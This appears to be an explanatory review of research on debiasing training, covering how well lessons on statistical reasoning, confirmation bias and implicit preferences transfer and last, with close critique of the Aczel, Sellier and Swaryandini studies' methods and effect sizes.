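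Combining two kinds of training may also slow forgetting. One study compared a game, a slideshow lecture and both together. After four weeks, the effects of the game and the slideshow alone had shrunk significantly, but the effect of the combination had not. People who received both also spent more time training, so this difference could be due to the extra time rather than the combination.

These results complicate the finding that most learning happens in the first round. A second session may add little immediate improvement but still protect against forgetting, though whether it does seems to depend on the bias.

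### Knowing a rule and using it

Research on statistical reasoning gives the best evidence that people can remember a rule and still not use it. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, under which averages from large samples are more reliable than those from small ones. For example, a restaurant's rating is more reliable after 500 reviews than after five. Brief laboratory training made people reason statistically more often and better.

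In a 1991 follow-up, Fong and Nisbett taught people the rule with examples from one of two subject areas, then tested them on both. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) report in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that the subject area made no difference immediately after training, but that two weeks later people did better in the area they had been taught in.

If people had forgotten the rule altogether, they would have done worse in both areas. The gap in performance suggests that many still knew the rule but needed familiar subject matter to recall it. An immediate test can't detect this problem, because the rule is still fresh and people are likely to try it on whatever comes next.

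Fong and Nisbett argued that the effects of their training largely didn't depend on the subject area. In *Statistical Reasoning*, a 1991 comment on their paper, Ploger and Wilson accepted that training had improved performance but pointed out that most students still didn't apply it to the example problems. Both can be right. If training raises the share of people who use a rule from 20% to 40%, that is a large improvement, but 60% still don't use it.

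One explanation is that people learn a rule together with the surface details of the examples, and later look for those details. Comparing examples that look different but share a structure might help. In earlier research that Aczel and colleagues describe, management students who learned a bargaining principle this way were nearly three times as likely to use it in an actual negotiation as students who had only read the cases.

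### Ten biases and a four-week wait

Aczel and colleagues tried the same approach on ten biases at once. They randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to two training groups of 50 and an untrained group of 54. The training took about three hours and came in two forms.

- **Awareness training** explained each bias, gave an example and suggested ways to avoid it.
- **Analogical training** asked small groups to find what several stories had in common before the trainer explained the bias. Students then recalled or imagined making the same mistake themselves and planned how to avoid it.

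One group received awareness training for six biases and analogical training for the other four, and the second group received the reverse. Everyone took a test before the training and again four weeks after it. The test covered nine of the biases, since the tenth, the planning fallacy, didn't suit the format.

Students with analogical training did better than untrained students only on the combined score for four statistical biases, such as ignoring how small a sample is. Students with awareness training did not do better than untrained students on that score. But the two kinds of training didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that comparing stories works better than a lecture. The students showed no significant improvement on framing, anchoring, sunk costs, overconfidence, or judging a decision by its outcome.

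Even the one positive result is uncertain. The researchers tested six outcomes, and the lowest p-value was 0.02. If the training had no effect, at least one of six independent tests would produce a p-value that low about 11% of the time.

The negative results are no more reliable, because the test had only one question for most biases. When half the students answer a question correctly, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a 15-point improvement.

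Aczel and colleagues were surprised that so little improvement lasted. But they tested nobody right after the training, so their results also can't show whether the students forgot how to avoid the other biases or never learned to.

Among students trained on the statistical biases, 58% of those given analogical training said they had made at least one everyday decision differently because of what they had learned, compared with 32% of those given awareness training. Korteling and colleagues reject this as a measure of transfer because it relies on self-reports. Someone who has spent more time imagining future decisions may also find it easier to remember one.

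Aczel and colleagues suggest that analogical training may work best when people lack the knowledge to solve a problem, as they often do with statistics. *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning training among French speakers, makes a similar argument about puzzles with tempting wrong answers. It cites evidence that people often sense that the tempting answer isn't fully justified, but don't know how to find the right one. Explaining the method helps them, while just telling them whether they were right hardly does. However, participants in the study solved 48 problems in a row, and the paper acknowledges that some may have improved through repetition alone.

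### A disguised business case

A more demanding test is whether people use their training when nothing reminds them of it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, among others, doubted that they would, because training may teach people to correct a bias only when prompted. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this at the French business school HEC Paris in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). Their study is the only one that met Korteling and colleagues' standard for transfer.

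They offered graduate students a session with the game from Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment. Among other things, the game taught players to look for evidence that could prove an idea wrong. For instance, to find out whether honey made a cake turn out well, a cook should bake another without honey and keep everything else the same.

The students also solved a business case in one of their regular courses. The syllabus didn't announce the case, different staff ran the two activities, and nobody mentioned a connection. Students who happened to play the game before the case counted as trained, and those who solved the case first counted as untrained.

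In the case, which is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the payoffs favor racing if the engine is unlikely to fail. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed in earlier races, and looks inconclusive on its own. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Students have to compare the two graphs to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on the day of the race.

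Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% made the wrong decision, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained students. Training therefore seems to have changed about 13 decisions in every 100. This is a 19% reduction in wrong decisions, the figure in the journal's abstract, although some copies of the paper give 29%. Korteling and colleagues treat the 19% as the share of students who showed transfer and call it too low to be substantial, but that share was even lower, at about 13%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is wide, at roughly 2 to 24 percentage points.

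### What the case can and cannot show

The students picked their own sessions instead of being randomly assigned, so those who played first may have differed from those who played later. The trained students did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18. The effect remained significant after adjusting for this score, grades, work experience, gender and English proficiency. The adjustments didn't include which of three degree programs a student was in, and students in different programs solved the case in different courses.

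Sellier and colleagues also compared students who played shortly before the case with those who played shortly after, since these should be more alike. Among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, 48.0% of the trained and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race. This gap was larger than in the full sample, which is evidence against the explanation that better decision-makers had signed up earlier.

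But the same figures give reason to doubt how long the effect lasts. The published percentages can be used to group the trained students by how much time had passed since they played.

| Time between game and case | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | 50 | 48.0% |
| More than 3 and up to 11 days | 75 | 62.7% |
| 43 to 52 days | 57 | 63.2% |
| Untrained | 108 | 72.2% |

Sellier and colleagues compared everyone trained up to 11 days earlier with those trained at least 43 days earlier. They found no significant difference and concluded that the effect had not weakened, but they didn't compare the second group with the untrained students. Those two groups differ by 9 points, with a margin of about 15 points either way, so the true difference could easily be zero. Combining everyone trained more than three days earlier still gives a 9-point difference from the untrained students,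 with a margin of about 12, so that difference could also be zero.

The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence of transfer within a few days but little after six weeks. The groups are too small to show that the effect faded, and differences between the degree programs could also explain the pattern.

The case tests for bias in only one direction. The right answer is to withdraw, so a student who had merely become more cautious would also do well. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that students' confidence in their decisions didn't explain the effect, but confidence is not the same as willingness to take a risk. A second case, in which the story favored withdrawing and the data favored racing, would show whether students had become less biased or only more cautious. Testing in both directions can reveal an overcorrected reward model in the same way.

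The students' written reasons are weak evidence that trained students applied the lesson about not searching only for support. They gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07, and about as many against it. But people may write down reasons to justify a decision they have already made, and a more cautious student would also give fewer arguments for racing.

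A different criticism, from Korteling and colleagues, is that the game may have taught people only to look for disconfirming evidence when testing a hypothesis, without changing their broader tendency to interpret and remember evidence selectively. The case can't rule this out. Still, people used what they learned without a reminder, on a problem that looked nothing like the training, which earlier researchers doubted they could do.

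### Changes that disappeared within days

Research on implicit preferences shows that an immediate test can be very misleading. Implicit preferences are automatic associations, such as between a racial group and something good or bad. Researchers usually infer them from how quickly people sort words and pictures.

In 2014 Lai and colleagues compared 17 short interventions meant to weaken implicit racial preferences, and about half worked immediately. In 2016 they reported that none of the successful interventions still had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days, according to *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes*.

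It isn't clear why these effects vanished so quickly when those of the bias-training games lasted for months. Perhaps the interventions changed what people were thinking about at the time, while the games taught rules that people could apply later. The games' follow-up tests also gave people time to reason, unlike a quick sorting task. An intervention's immediate effect did not predict its effect a few days later, so ranking the interventions by immediate effect would not have helped a practitioner choose among them.

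### What newer research changes

A recent meta-analysis gives a more modest estimate of the benefits than the game experiments do. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that measured how often students committed biases, training reduced biases by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). At that size, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones.

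Morewedge and colleagues reported overall effects of about 1.1 standard deviations for their games after two and three months. Their figure isn't directly comparable with the meta-analysis's, because it measures change from a first test to a later one without subtracting the change in an untrained group. The meta-analysis also found that judging probability by resemblance seemed difficult to overcome, but this bias shrank the most in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments. Practice at the tests and differences in training and questions could each explain part of both discrepancies.

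Even 0.26 may be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods and found some risk that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. They also leave open whether the learning carries over beyond the classroom. *Change my mind* (2025), the University of Queensland's announcement of the results, overstates them by claiming that training can reverse erroneous thinking. The trials showed only a small average improvement on targeted tasks.

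Some newer studies have tested people after a longer delay or trained them for longer. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* tested a program for high school students on causal illusions, in which people see cause and effect where there is none. For example, someone may credit a pill with a recovery that happens just as often without it. The students still showed a benefit after six months, twice the longest follow-up in Korteling and colleagues' review, on a task with a different set-up and content. But the new task had the same underlying structure as the earlier one, and the researchers recommend testing the program on less similar problems.

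Longer courses may achieve more than single sessions. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (2026) describes the benefits of earlier training as fairly modest in size and duration, and reports that whole classes in critical thinking can help. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* cites a study in which social science students improved more at statistical reasoning between their first and last years of college than humanities or natural science students did. Students choose their own subjects, so some of that difference may come from who chose social science.

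Professionals can also benefit from a single session. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested most of one European country's national risk analysts, who forecast threats such as wars and pandemics, and a matched group of master's students. The experiment included judgments about national risk and unrelated judgments. The study extends the evidence to people whose biases could affect public spending, but it did not repeat the disguised test that Sellier and colleagues gave their students.
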